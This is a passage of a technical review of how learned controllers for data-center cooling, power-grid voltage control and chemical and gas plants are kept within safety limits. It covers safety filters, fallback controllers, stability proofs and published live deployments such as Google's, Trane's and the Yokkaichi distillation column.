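The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, as Zhan and colleagues did in a Chinese data center. Fujimoto and colleagues train a second model to generate actions similar to those in the log and choose the best of these. They prove that a version of this method does at least as well as the logged controller from any recorded state if the plant has finitely many states and no randomness, but a server hall has neither property. The proof also concerns reward, so it would guarantee that an aisle stays below its limit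 only if the logged controller kept it there and the reward reflected that.

Staying close to the data also limits how much a policy can improve. If a PID controller always took the same action in the same state, the log contains no alternatives to compare, and a policy that stays strictly within the log can only copy the controller. Any improvement then depends on extrapolation or on variation in the log from setpoint changes and manual interventions.

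The hotel project shows both sides of this trade-off. After abandoning their simulator, Ali and colleagues trained a policy on recorded data. The first version's valve openings differed from the existing controller's by 49 to 90 percentage points. They now penalize departures from an already installed policy and check each new version on days held back from training. So far the installed policy has run only in shadow mode, where the software records its recommendations without carrying them out. Ali and colleagues conclude that only a live pilot can show whether the learned controller is better than the old one. Until then, the old controller keeps setting the valves, so new data still mainly reflect its settings.

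## Data-center cooling systems in operation and what protects them

Most learned cooling controllers have only been tested in simulation or, like the hotel project's policy, have only logged recommendations. A few have run real equipment for weeks or months. The old controller, which could take over again, and limits on the new controller's commands provided most of the protection against a bad command overheating the servers.

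### Google's cooling plants

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings, which operators reviewed and entered by hand. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but told the developers that following the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018 the software directly controlled the cooling in several data centers, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

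Every five minutes, the control software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would result from different combinations of actions. The software then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints.

When direct control launched, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than the historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% lower. A comparison with the past cannot separate the software's effect from changes in equipment or server load over the same period. The better-known figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy comes from the 2016 system. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, note that critics later faulted that claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

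Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the 2018 system:

1. The software estimates its uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
2. Two layers of checks examine each chosen action. The cloud software applies constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system then applies its own.
3. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
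5. After a violation, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
6. The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
7. Conventional rules stand by as a backup.
8. Operators can override the software at any time.

The checks can guarantee that a command, such as a fan speed, stays within a fixed range, but they can't guarantee this for a future temperature, which has to be predicted. Gamble and Gao also limited the software to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. That range may have been the strongest protection, but they published neither its width nor the number of violations.

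Their account dates from a few months after launch, so its numbers describe Google's data centers in 2018, not today. It also doesn't establish what kind of controller this was. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind and Google, say their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers.

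The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the method used by Luo and colleagues is close to predictive control with a short horizon. Their networks predict average power over the next 15 minutes, which is three control steps, and the software usually takes the action with the best prediction. Whether the method is called predictive control hardly matters for safety, since the temperature limits in both systems depend on a network's predictions.

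### A learned filter in two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues tested their controller at two cooling plants with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Neither plant served a data center, but the paper includes details missing from the Google account.

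Ten neural networks, trained with different starting weights, each predict the plant's energy use and 24 readings that have limits. For each limited reading, they predict the highest value over the next 15 minutes, or the lowest if the limit is a minimum. For an upper limit $u$, an action passes the filter if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. If the limit on supply water is 7.2 °C and the average prediction is 7.0 °C, the action passes when the networks disagree by 0.1 °C and fails when they disagree by 0.3 °C.

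The filter's margin is one standard deviation, $\sigma$. Even if $\sigma$ matched the true error and the errors were Gaussian, an action at the edge of the filter would break the limit 16% of the time. The risk can be higher in practice because $\sigma$ measures disagreement, which can be far smaller than the error. When warmer water saves energy, the optimizer increases the risk further by favoring actions close to the limit.

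Luo and colleagues write that the filter's limits on future readings hold if the prediction model is correct. They considered the alternatives, but found it very hard to get penalty values from facility managers and impossible to guarantee a hard limit on future readings. The buildings' managers accepted a small number of violations, which might not be acceptable in a server hall.

The filter also covers only the next 15 minutes and does not check that a safe action will exist afterwards. This may be enough for most settings, but it was not enough for choosing how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours. If one was stopped, the others had to provide enough cooling for those two hours, which is eight times the filter's horizon. Luo and colleagues therefore made this decision with rules based on engineering knowledge and past data instead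 of the learned model.

The software explored in about 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day. It chose among promising actions and gave a bonus to those for which the networks' predictions of energy use differed. The filter still applied to these actions, though its predictions were presumably least reliable for them.

Each test lasted three months, in the season between warm and cool weather. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one alternated daily. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after every switch and compared the controllers over hours with similar outside temperature and building load. The savings were 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Rawat attributes the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the gain over an average plant would probably be larger.

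This is a much better comparison than Google's, but it tests savings more than protection. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near full capacity and the optimizer has few choices. Limits are also hardest to keep under those conditions, which are rare in a mild season. The learned controller met its limits most of the time, about as often as the old one. Both broke some limits, partly because the limits were too tight.

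### Limits that nobody had written down

Besides the 24 limits on readings, the controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions. The action constraints were guaranteed to hold because the software only generates actions that satisfy them.

Getting the list right was difficult. Facility managers can recognize an unacceptable condition when they see one, but they had never had to list them all in advance, let alone write them as inequalities. One temperature limit turned out to be a nested formula of six other quantities, some measured and some that a manager could change.

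The constraints could also contradict each other. For example, one rule might require a flow of at least 200 liters per second while two chillers run, and another might cap the flow at 150 while only one pump is available. With two chillers and one pump, no flow satisfies both. Several times, such conflicts left the software with no permitted action, and Luo and colleagues had to work out with Trane which constraints were necessary. They also compared the old and new controllers' decisions and found cases in which the old one took actions that the constraints forbade the new one to take. Trane agreed to relax those constraints.

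Operators can tell when a constraint is too strict, because the software stops or saves less energy than it should, but they get no such warning of a missing constraint until the plant reaches the condition it should have excluded. Revising the list of constraints as problems appear will therefore tend to loosen it. A proof does not solve this problem, because it covers only the limits that someone wrote down.

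Sensors caused similar trouble. The learned controller had adapted to an offset between the chillers' sensors and the one in the shared supply pipe, but such offsets drifted, and recalibration made the readings jump.

The violation check also uses the shared-pipe sensor to determine whether the supply water has exceeded its limit. If the sensor reads 1 °C too low, the controller can hold the reading at 7.2 °C while the water is at 8.2 °C. The networks learn from the same false readings, and the check detects no violation. Comparing the sensors would show that they disagree, but not which is correct.

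The team also found missing data, physically impossible values, sensors stuck on one reading, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, and the software could fill a short gap with an earlier reading. Other faults were found only because people were watching the controller closely or because the plant had disengaged it. Ali and colleagues prove a bound on how much any single corrupt reading can influence the forecaster in their hotel system. This protects against an isolated bad value, but drift is harder to guard against because it is a long run of readings that are each only slightly wrong.

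A chiller's performance also changes. Scale and dirt reduce its capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, but each day provides only about 300 measurements, so the predictions can be out of date just after a cleaning.

### Two thousand hours in a Chinese data center

Zhan and colleagues ran their policy in two commercial data-center server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. The policy directly set the fans and valves of the air-handling units, and no filter checked what temperatures its commands would lead to. The temperature limits were included only as penalties in the reward, with the target of keeping the cold aisles below 25 °C.

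The data center's operator handed over control in stages. The policy first received four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them, which meant 11 in room A and 10 in room B. The table gives the savings relative to PID control and the length of each comparison:

| Units under the policy | Savings, room A | Savings, room B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% | three days, 6.5 to 7.5 hours each |
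| 6 | 16% | 16% | about six days |
| all | 21% | 20% | 24 hours in A, 55 hours in B |

These percentages refer to the energy the air-handling units use per unit of server energy. The savings equal about 1% of the servers' consumption. The PID measurements date from May and the last tests from the autumn, which could distort the comparison. But Zhan and colleagues also compared the hours just before and after the policy took over all the units, when server load and water temperature were steady, and the energy ratio fell clearly in both rooms.

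No temperature violation was observed in more than 2,000 hours of testing. However, a system that averaged a dozen violations a year could still go that long without one, and not all of the hours tested the same setup. In the longest test, 14 days in room B, the policy controlled four units while the other six stayed on PID.

The six units outside the policy's control protected room B. As an illustration, assume that each unit in the room normally delivers 60% of its maximum airflow. If the policy stopped all four of its units, the other six could replace the lost air by running at 100%, so the policy could safely control four units whatever it did. If it controlled six units and stopped them all, the remaining four would have to run at 150%, which is impossible. The actual protection was weaker than this because the policy's four units mainly served two cold aisles, which the other six may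 not have reached equally well. Still, leaving some units outside the policy's control is the only feature of this deployment that resembles a worst-case guarantee, and that protection disappears once the policy controls every unit.

One test included a disturbance, in which the load on a server rack fell sharply and then rose again. The cooling unit controlled by the policy adjusted promptly, while the fan speed of the neighboring unit under PID control did not change. This result favors the policy, but one rack is a small part of a room that draws about 600 kW.

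According to the paper's appendix, the team filtered out faulty sensor data, evaluated candidate policies on recorded data, inspected their outputs without applying them, and smoothed the commands. The appendix gives no rule for when PID control would take over again. The operator may well have had one, but it isn't part of the published safety case.

#### The testbed

Zhan and colleagues built a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit to try methods that were too risky for production rooms. They lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C to make the task harder and ran each controller for six hours at each of three load levels.

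Two learned controllers saved energy but let the air exceed the 22 °C limit. One was CCA, an earlier data-center method that normally learns in a simulator but here had to learn from logs. The other was CQL, a common offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data. This is meant to discourage unfamiliar actions, but it took a trial on real equipment to show that it did not keep the air cool enough. Zhan and colleagues' own policy kept the air below 22 °C throughout.

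They also multiplied the weight of the cold-aisle penalty by 5 and by 10. The limit held each time and energy use changed little, so the result on this testbed did not depend on the particular weight chosen. They nonetheless acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety under special conditions, and suggest a method with explicit constraints as future work. The literature that Ullah and colleagues reviewed supports that suggestion. In it, a controller that first imitated existing control and then had its actions corrected before use had far fewer thermal violations than one that relied on the reward, and still saved substantial power.

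### How early a fallback has to act

The Trane trials had the most clearly described fallback. The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the learned controller could act only after an operator flipped a switch. The rule-based controller took over again automatically if the learned one violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Luo and colleagues or Trane could also turn off the learned controller by hand. After any of these events, a person had to flip the switch again to re-enable it, which kept the plant from switching back and forth between the two controllers.

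Google's automatic switch also acts only after a limit has been violated, which is reasonable for comfort in a shopping center but too late for a limit that must never be violated.

The cold aisle from the discussion of safety filters shows how far the temperature can exceed the limit when the old controller takes over only after a violation. Without cooling, the aisle warms by 0.75 °C per five-minute step, and its cooling level can rise by only 0.25 per step. Suppose a learned controller has let the cooling fall to 0.25 and the aisle is just under its 27 °C limit, so the monitor detects no violation. Five minutes later the aisle is at 27.5 °C and the old controller takes over. It raises the cooling to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and the temperature peaks at 27.75 °C.

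To prevent this, the switch would have to happen at 26.25 °C, or at 25.5 °C if the cooling had fallen to zero. The right moment depends on what the plant is doing as well as on its temperature. A gradual handover, which Google uses to protect the equipment, has to start even earlier.

A safety filter calculates the last moment at which a backup controller can still keep the system within its limit, using a bound on the model's error. The operators in these deployments already had a backup controller with years of service in the same plant, which is usually the hardest part to obtain, but the published designs do not include the calculation. Without it, the fallback limits how long a violation lasts but does not prevent one.

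A fallback is also only as good as the controller it switches to. Trane's rule-based control sometimes violated the written limits too, and no controller can get more cooling from the machines than they can produce.

### Checking actions in a digital twin

Some developers want to catch bad control actions by testing them in a digital twin before they reach the plant. A digital twin is a simulation that software keeps matched to a particular plant using the plant's latest measurements. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba. The paper cites industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trust AI-based decisions in data centers fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

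Several learned policies each propose an action. The digital twin simulates the consequences, and the software replaces any action that would break a limit with the nearest one that would not. The software then selects the best candidate, and an engineer can approve it, change it or fall back on a more conservative policy.

This is a safety filter with a nominal model. It tests a single predicted future and adds no margin for the twin's error. Zhang and colleagues report average errors between 0.5 and 2.9% for six quantities, which is good for a whole cooling plant. For return air at 35 °C, their error of 0.97% would be about 0.3 °C. But an average is a poor guide to the largest error, and the six quantities do not include the air temperature at the server inlet, where the 27 °C limit applies.

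The results also come from the twin. Controlling the air-handling units alone saved 3.08% compared with rule-based control, and controlling the chilled-water temperature as well raised this to 4.09%. Temperature and humidity stayed within their limits throughout. However, the policies were trained and selected in the same simulation. If it underestimates the inlet air temperature by 1 °C, the same error affects the training, the check on the policies' actions and the final evaluation, so the results don't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues call for trials in a range of real data centers and for algorithms that account for the twin's uncertainty.

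Having an engineer approve each action would provide an independent check, but it would be a lot of work. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and Google's operators had already found it too laborious to carry out recommendations by hand. In practice, people would probably review only unusual actions, which the software would have to identify.

The twin would be more useful with a measured bound on its worst error in predicting server inlet temperature. The software could subtract that bound from the 27 °C limit before testing each action. The check would then hold for every plant where the twin's error stays within the bound, but the stricter limit would reduce the 4% savings.

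### Liquid cooling and replayed data

Two studies of the Frontier supercomputer use a year of its recorded operation, and neither controlled the machine. In the first, Jadhav and Liu built a physical simulation of the water loop that carries heat away from the cabinets. The loop's pumps run at fixed speeds, with a flow of about 200 kg/s in winter and 350 to 400 kg/s in summer. They calculate that the plant pumps 2.9 times as much water as thermal safety requires.

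Reducing the flow alone cut simulated energy use by 20.4%. Optimizing the supply temperature as well raised the savings to 30.1%, or 27.8% with limits on how fast the pumps and other equipment could change. The optimizer has a hard constraint that keeps the return water in each of the three parallel branches below the equipment's temperature limit, but the constraint applies only to the temperatures that the model predicts. The model describes steady operation, so it cannot show what happens in the minutes after a large computing job starts, when the surplus flow would matter most.

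In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) use operating records to train a model that predicts how much power the cooling and other support equipment should need under given conditions. They count anything above the prediction as waste, which comes to about 85 MWh for the year. They then replay each ten-minute interval with slightly warmer water or less flow, and conclude that such changes could have recovered up to 96% of the waste.

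The 85 MWh figure is doubtful because it could be entirely model error. The model's average error is 26 kW. If it overestimates and underestimates by equal amounts, it would show an average of about 13 kW of waste even in a plant that wasted nothing, or 108 MWh over the recorded hours. The method also learned what is normal from the plant's usual operation, so it would miss the constant overpumping that the first study found.

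The replay has explicit guardrails. No branch may fall below 90% of its recorded flow, and the supply water may warm by at most 1.5 °C and not beyond a fixed cap. A change must also preserve most of the calculated heat removal. These limits are easy to check, and a live controller could use them. But the replay keeps the recorded return temperatures, even though the same server heat would raise them when the water is warmer and there is less of it. For example, if supply water at 22 °C returns at 32 °C, cutting the flow by 10% and warming the supply to 23.5 °C would raise the return temperature to about 34.6 °C, while the replay would still assume 32 °C. None of the guardrails caps the return temperature, so a change could pass all of them and still overheat the loop.

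### From a simulator to a working hall

NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin announced a joint trial on 29 June 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *NTTデータとダイキン、AIによるサーバー内部の熱状態予測からデータセンターの冷却を最適化する共同検証を開始* (2026). From July, AI was to predict the thermal state inside the servers, and the cooling was to follow those predictions, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Both reports appeared before the trial began, so they give no results on savings or safety.

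Naug and colleagues propose moving a policy from simulation to operation in four phases. Developers first train the policy and build a safety layer in the simulator. They then connect real control hardware to a simulated plant. In the third phase, the policy runs in shadow mode in a real data center, where engineers compare its logged decisions with those of the existing controller. The policy takes over the equipment only in the last phase, step by step.

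The order is sensible, but the phases test different things. Shadow mode can expose absurd commands and faulty data connections without risk to the servers, but it doesn't show how the hall would respond, because the old controller is still in control. Only partial handover tests that response. The Chinese trial shows how to do this with some protection, by giving the policy control of no more units than the others can replace. Operators should calculate that number beforehand and make handing over any more units a separate decision, with a safety filter or a tested fallback in place.

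### The systems and the kinds of guarantee

None of the published descriptions gives a probability that the limits hold over a whole run, or an allowance for expected violations. The table therefore lists the other three kinds of support for a safety claim and the component each system relies on in the worst case.

| System | Robust guarantee | Penalty in the reward | Live record | What carries the worst case |
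|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's direct control, Gamble and Gao | for commands only | none described | several data centers, no violation count published | narrow operating range, return to conventional rules, operators |
| Trane trials, Luo and colleagues | for the 59 action constraints only | none, a learned filter instead | three months per site, limits met about as often as under the old rules | rules for the number of chillers, return to the old controller |
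| Chinese data center, Zhan and colleagues | none | yes | over 2,000 hours, no violation observed | PID units during partial handover, afterwards the policy itself |
| DCVerse, Zhang and colleagues | none, the check assumes an exact twin | yes, in training | none, simulation | twin check, optional approval by an engineer |
| Frontier water loop, Jadhav and Liu | none, the limit applies to the model's prediction | none | none, simulation | nothing tested |
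| Frontier replay, Jadhav and Liu | none, guardrails on flow and supply temperature | none | none, recorded data | nothing tested |

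## Learned control in power grids and process plants

A server hall takes minutes to overheat, and more cooling is nearly always the right response. Power grids are harder to protect because some emergencies require a response within a fraction of a second, and an action that corrects the voltage at one point can disturb it at another. Process plants often change slowly enough for an operator to step in, but many handle flammable or toxic materials, so a mistake can do far more harm than a server outage.

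### Stability by construction

Distribution grids, the low-voltage networks that connect customers to substations, normally have to keep the voltage at every connection point (bus) within 5% of its rated value. Solar power and car charging can change the voltage faster than the grid's mechanical equipment can correct it, but the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid are fast enough. They can raise the local voltage by injecting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering energy, or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

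Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, train a small neural network for each inverter. Its only input is the voltage at its own bus, because most distribution grids have no real-time communication. Let $v$ be the list of voltage deviations from the rated value and $u(v)$ the cuts in reactive power that the controllers command. The matrix $X$ describes how strongly reactive power at each bus affects the voltage at every bus. If nothing else changes, each update gives

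$$v_{t+1}=v_t-X\,u(v_t)$$

With a single bus and a controller of slope $k$, this becomes $v_{t+1}=(1-xk)\,v_t$. If $xk=1$, one update removes the deviation. If $xk$ is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. If $xk$ is above 2, the swings grow.

Several controllers can destabilize a grid even if each would be stable alone. Cui and colleagues give an example with two controlled buses and

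$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0.20&-0.16\\-0.16&0.97\end{pmatrix}$$

Alone, the first controller could have any slope up to 10 and the second any slope up to about 2.06. But if they run together with slopes of 9.9 and 2.0, the oscillation grows by 67% at every update. The stability condition therefore has to cover the whole network:

$$u_i(0)=0,\qquad 0<\frac{du_i}{dv_i}<k_i\ \text{ for every bus } i,\qquad \mathrm{diag}(k)\prec 2X^{-1}$$

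The symbol $\prec$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one is positive definite. Under this condition, small deviations from the rated voltage decay exponentially.

In the proof, each update near the rated voltage multiplies the deviations by $I-XD$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the controllers' slopes. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $I-D^{1/2}XD^{1/2}$. The slope limits keep the eigenvalues of $D^{1/2}XD^{1/2}$ between 0 and 2, so the eigenvalues of $I-XD$ lie between −1 and 1, and repeated updates shrink every deviation.

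In the example, a single slope limit for all buses would have to be about 2.0. Cui and colleagues instead choose a separate limit for each bus to leave the most room for learning. With both buses weighted equally, their method gives limits of about 7.3 and 1.5.

Each neural network is a piecewise-linear function, and training can change the slope of each piece only between 0 and $k_i$, so every network that training can produce meets the condition, even one that performs poorly. In simulations, these controllers outperformed both linear controllers and unconstrained neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) uses the same idea to control grid frequency. In its simulations, reinforcement learning without a stability condition sometimes produced unstable controllers.

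### Sharing measurements between controllers

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, let controllers use voltages from other buses too. Their controllers calculate a target $\phi(v)$ for the reactive power at each bus, and every update moves the actual values a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way to the target. Instead of a condition on each bus, they need only a joint one:

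$$\big(\phi(v)-\phi(v')\big)^\top(v-v')\le 0\quad\text{for all } v, v'$$

Higher voltages must, on balance, lead to less reactive power, though one bus may break this rule if others make up for it. To satisfy the rule automatically, Yuan and colleagues train neural networks that can represent only convex functions and use the negative of their gradient as $\phi$.

Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the operating point $v^*$ that shrinks at every update:

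$$D(v)=(v-v^*)^\top X^{-1}(v-v^*)$$

They expand $D$ after one update and use the joint condition to drop a term that can only help. What remains is smaller than the old $D$ if

$$\epsilon<\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{2}{1+L^2\|X\|^2}\Big\}$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$ and $\|X\|$ the norm of $X$. If $L\|X\|=3$, for example, each update may cover less than a fifth of the distance to the target. A small enough step always exists, but smaller steps mean slower correction.

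Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated model of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses and 13 solar generators. They trained the controllers on 22 days of data from February 2020 and tested them on 29 February with random noise added, using a combined measure of voltage deviations and power losses. Compared with no control, this measure fell by 67.5% when the controllers did not communicate and by 70.6% when all 13 shared their measurements. An optimizer with complete information about the grid reduced it by 80.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came without communication, which matters because communication adds ways for the system to fail.

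### What the stability proof leaves out

A stable grid can still violate its voltage limits. On the single bus with $xk=1.9$, a sudden deviation of 8% is followed by deviations of −7.2%, 6.5%, −5.8%, 5.2% and −4.7%. The voltage converges, as the theorem guarantees, but the first five readings, counting the initial 8%, are outside the 5% band. Yuan and colleagues leave limits during such transients to future work. Their training problem also has no hard voltage limits, because the inverters may not have enough reactive power to meet them, so the grid can also settle at a voltage outside the band. These voltage controllers guarantee only convergence, although Su and colleagues list Lyapunov methods among those that guarantee hard constraints.

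Yuan and colleagues clip each target to what the inverter can deliver, a step they say their theoretical analysis does not include. Clipping is harmless if each controller uses only its own voltage, because a clipped decreasing function still never increases. But if controllers share measurements, clipping one output can violate the joint condition. This is most likely when voltage deviations are large, which is when control matters most.

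The proofs also depend on $X$, which changes when operators switch lines. If $xk$ was 1.5 and a switching operation makes the voltage 50% more sensitive to reactive power, $xk$ becomes 2.25 and the oscillation grows by 25% per update. Yuan and colleagues mention that operators reconfigure distribution grids frequently, and suggest calculating the limit on $\epsilon$ in advance or lowering $\epsilon$ during operation until the controllers work well. With the second approach, however, the operator discovers the instability on the live grid. It is safer to use slopes that meet the condition in every planned configuration, although correction is then slower.

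The controllers of Cui and colleagues do not communicate, so communication faults cannot affect them during operation. For controllers that do communicate, Yuan and colleagues prove that bounded errors cause only bounded extra deviations, but they do not calculate whether the total deviation stays within 5%. In their simulation, measurement noise of 1% raised the cost by less than half a percent, but a lost or outdated message can cause a much larger error than this noise.

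Giving each bus its own slope limit also makes it easier to replace a faulty controller. Any standard voltage rule that stays within the limit for its bus can take over from a neural network, and the proof still holds for the whole grid. If the controllers share measurements, replacing one can break the condition they must satisfy together.

Yuan and colleagues assume that ordinary power flows change much more slowly than the controllers act, and they leave out the inverters' internal dynamics. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that separating slow and fast dynamics in this way can hide instabilities that arise when the two interact. The paper's method estimates the probability of voltage collapse on a small four-bus system, so it can reveal such a risk but does not rule it out.

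Other researchers target the voltage limits directly but offer no proof of safety. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) trains a policy to switch connections in a simulated grid. The policy lowered the monthly share of voltage violations from between 1.5 and 4.3% to below 0.5%. Some violations remained, and the result does not limit how severe they could be.

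### Live cases in power systems

Su and colleagues also collected public cases of reinforcement learning on real equipment. These were in power stations and buildings, and none involved controlling the grid itself. They report that grid researchers mostly use simulated environments because of the safety risk.

Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA developed a gas turbine controller that combines a digital twin with reinforcement learning to adjust the turbine inlet temperature. It has run on four turbines. Another learned controller, DeepThermal, optimized combustion in four Chinese coal-fired power stations. Its developers trained it on one to two years of logs from more than 800 sensors, and it adjusted about 100 control variables. In live tests at three load levels, it improved combustion efficiency by at most 0.52%.

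The DeepThermal tests lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours each, which is long enough to measure efficiency but provides almost no evidence about rare failures. The method also relies on a Lagrangian penalty, so it has no safety guarantee to compensate for the limited testing.

Su and colleagues do not separate ordinary from safe reinforcement learning in this list because they reason that any method in real use must avoid violating constraints. But a safety case has to show that a method avoids violations, and deployment alone is not enough evidence.

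Their advice on where to use these methods is more careful. They consider safe reinforcement learning unsuitable for protective relays, which must isolate faults within milliseconds, because training cannot cover every type of fault. They prefer optimization with an explicit model for the central dispatch of power stations. They also advise against safe reinforcement learning where data are scarce, as in extreme weather, and suggest starting with microgrids and buildings.

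### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of learned control in a working process plant is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, supplied the controller, which uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP.

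The controller sets two valves directly. It has to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain and snow upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automatic control had not worked, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa.

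According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers prepared for the live test by building a simulator from the plant's design information and training the controller in it. They also compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then ran it on live data while experienced operators judged its recommendations. Control Global adds that operators entered the accepted recommendations by hand for six months. Unlike shadow mode, this phase shows how the plant responds to the recommendations, and operators can still reject any of them.

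The controller then ran the valves for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over during that time, and all of the column's product met its specification. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted the controller's commands. The plant's existing alarms, interlocks and links to the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems stayed active, and operators could stop the AI at any time.

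Some operators were uneasy at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant staff member recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. The staff also say that the AI keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level and that they would like to reach 2%.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran stably through temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

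By the same calculation as for the Chinese server rooms, four years (about 35,000 hours) without a serious fault gives a 95% upper bound of about three faults in four years, compared with 13 a year for the server rooms. This evidence is much stronger, but it comes from the plant's owner and the supplier, who do not define a "problem". They also do not report how often, after the first 35 days, the rule-based limits corrected a command or an interlock acted. If the limits intervened every week, the record would be better evidence that the limits work than that the learned policy is safe.

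The accounts also leave some doubt about whether one model ran throughout. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa praised the controller because the same model remained usable after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa later wrote that a new version, modified using data from the first test, started in April 2022 after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the evidence that the controller tolerates changes to the plant is much weaker.

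### A gas plant and a water plant

In 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco put several coordinated learned controllers, called FKDPP agents, in control of a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less electricity. These were initial results from the companies, which were still evaluating the system.

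They trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and rely on the existing plant's safety functions. The announcement does not explain how the agents coordinate or what the others do if one stops. These details matter because, as the two-bus example shows, testing each controller alone could miss an instability that appears only when they run together.

A water treatment project in Alberta is at an earlier stage, with software that only predicts sensor readings and takes no actions. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more than two years of logs from a membrane filtration pilot in Drayton Valley to train models of the plant's behavior. They then tested candidate settings, such as the learning rate, on these models to avoid experimenting on the plant.

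The neural-network models tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps, which is less than two minutes at one reading per second. A simpler model, which finds similar moments in the logs and replays what happened next, produced realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps, though it was less accurate for other sensors. Because it uses only recorded data, it avoids absurd predictions but cannot show how the plant would behave in conditions the logs do not contain. A model like this can help engineers choose a learning rate, but it could not support a worst-case guarantee for a controller.

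### What makes a guarantee easier or harder

| Plant | Time to respond | Known safe action | Interacting controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hall | minutes | more cooling, if capacity remains | about ten cooling units per room in the Chinese trial |
| Voltage control in a distribution grid | too short for mechanical equipment | none that suits every bus, but a standard rule with a limited slope can take over | one per inverter, 13 in the San Diego model |
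| Emergency control of a large grid | 100 to 300 milliseconds | depends on the fault | possibly very many, in a network that can exceed 60,000 buses |
| Yokkaichi column | operators acted about every 15 minutes | return to conventional operation, or shutdown | one, with two valves |
| Fadhili gas unit | not published | existing safety functions | several learned agents |

The time available determines which safety methods engineers can use. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a safety filter to plan a return to a safe state, or for a person to check the command. Su and colleagues give a range of 100 to 300 milliseconds for emergency control of a grid, while the planner that Nath and colleagues built for robots needed at least 360 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Stability by construction avoids this problem because all the difficult calculation happens before operation, and the inverter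 then only has to evaluate a small neural network.

Engineers can build a backup controller around a known safe action, such as full cooling in a server hall. A voltage controller has no such action, because injecting reactive power helps when the voltage is low but does harm when it is high. Switching the controllers off is also unsafe if the grid goes outside its limits without them, as the San Diego model did in some of the high-voltage cases.

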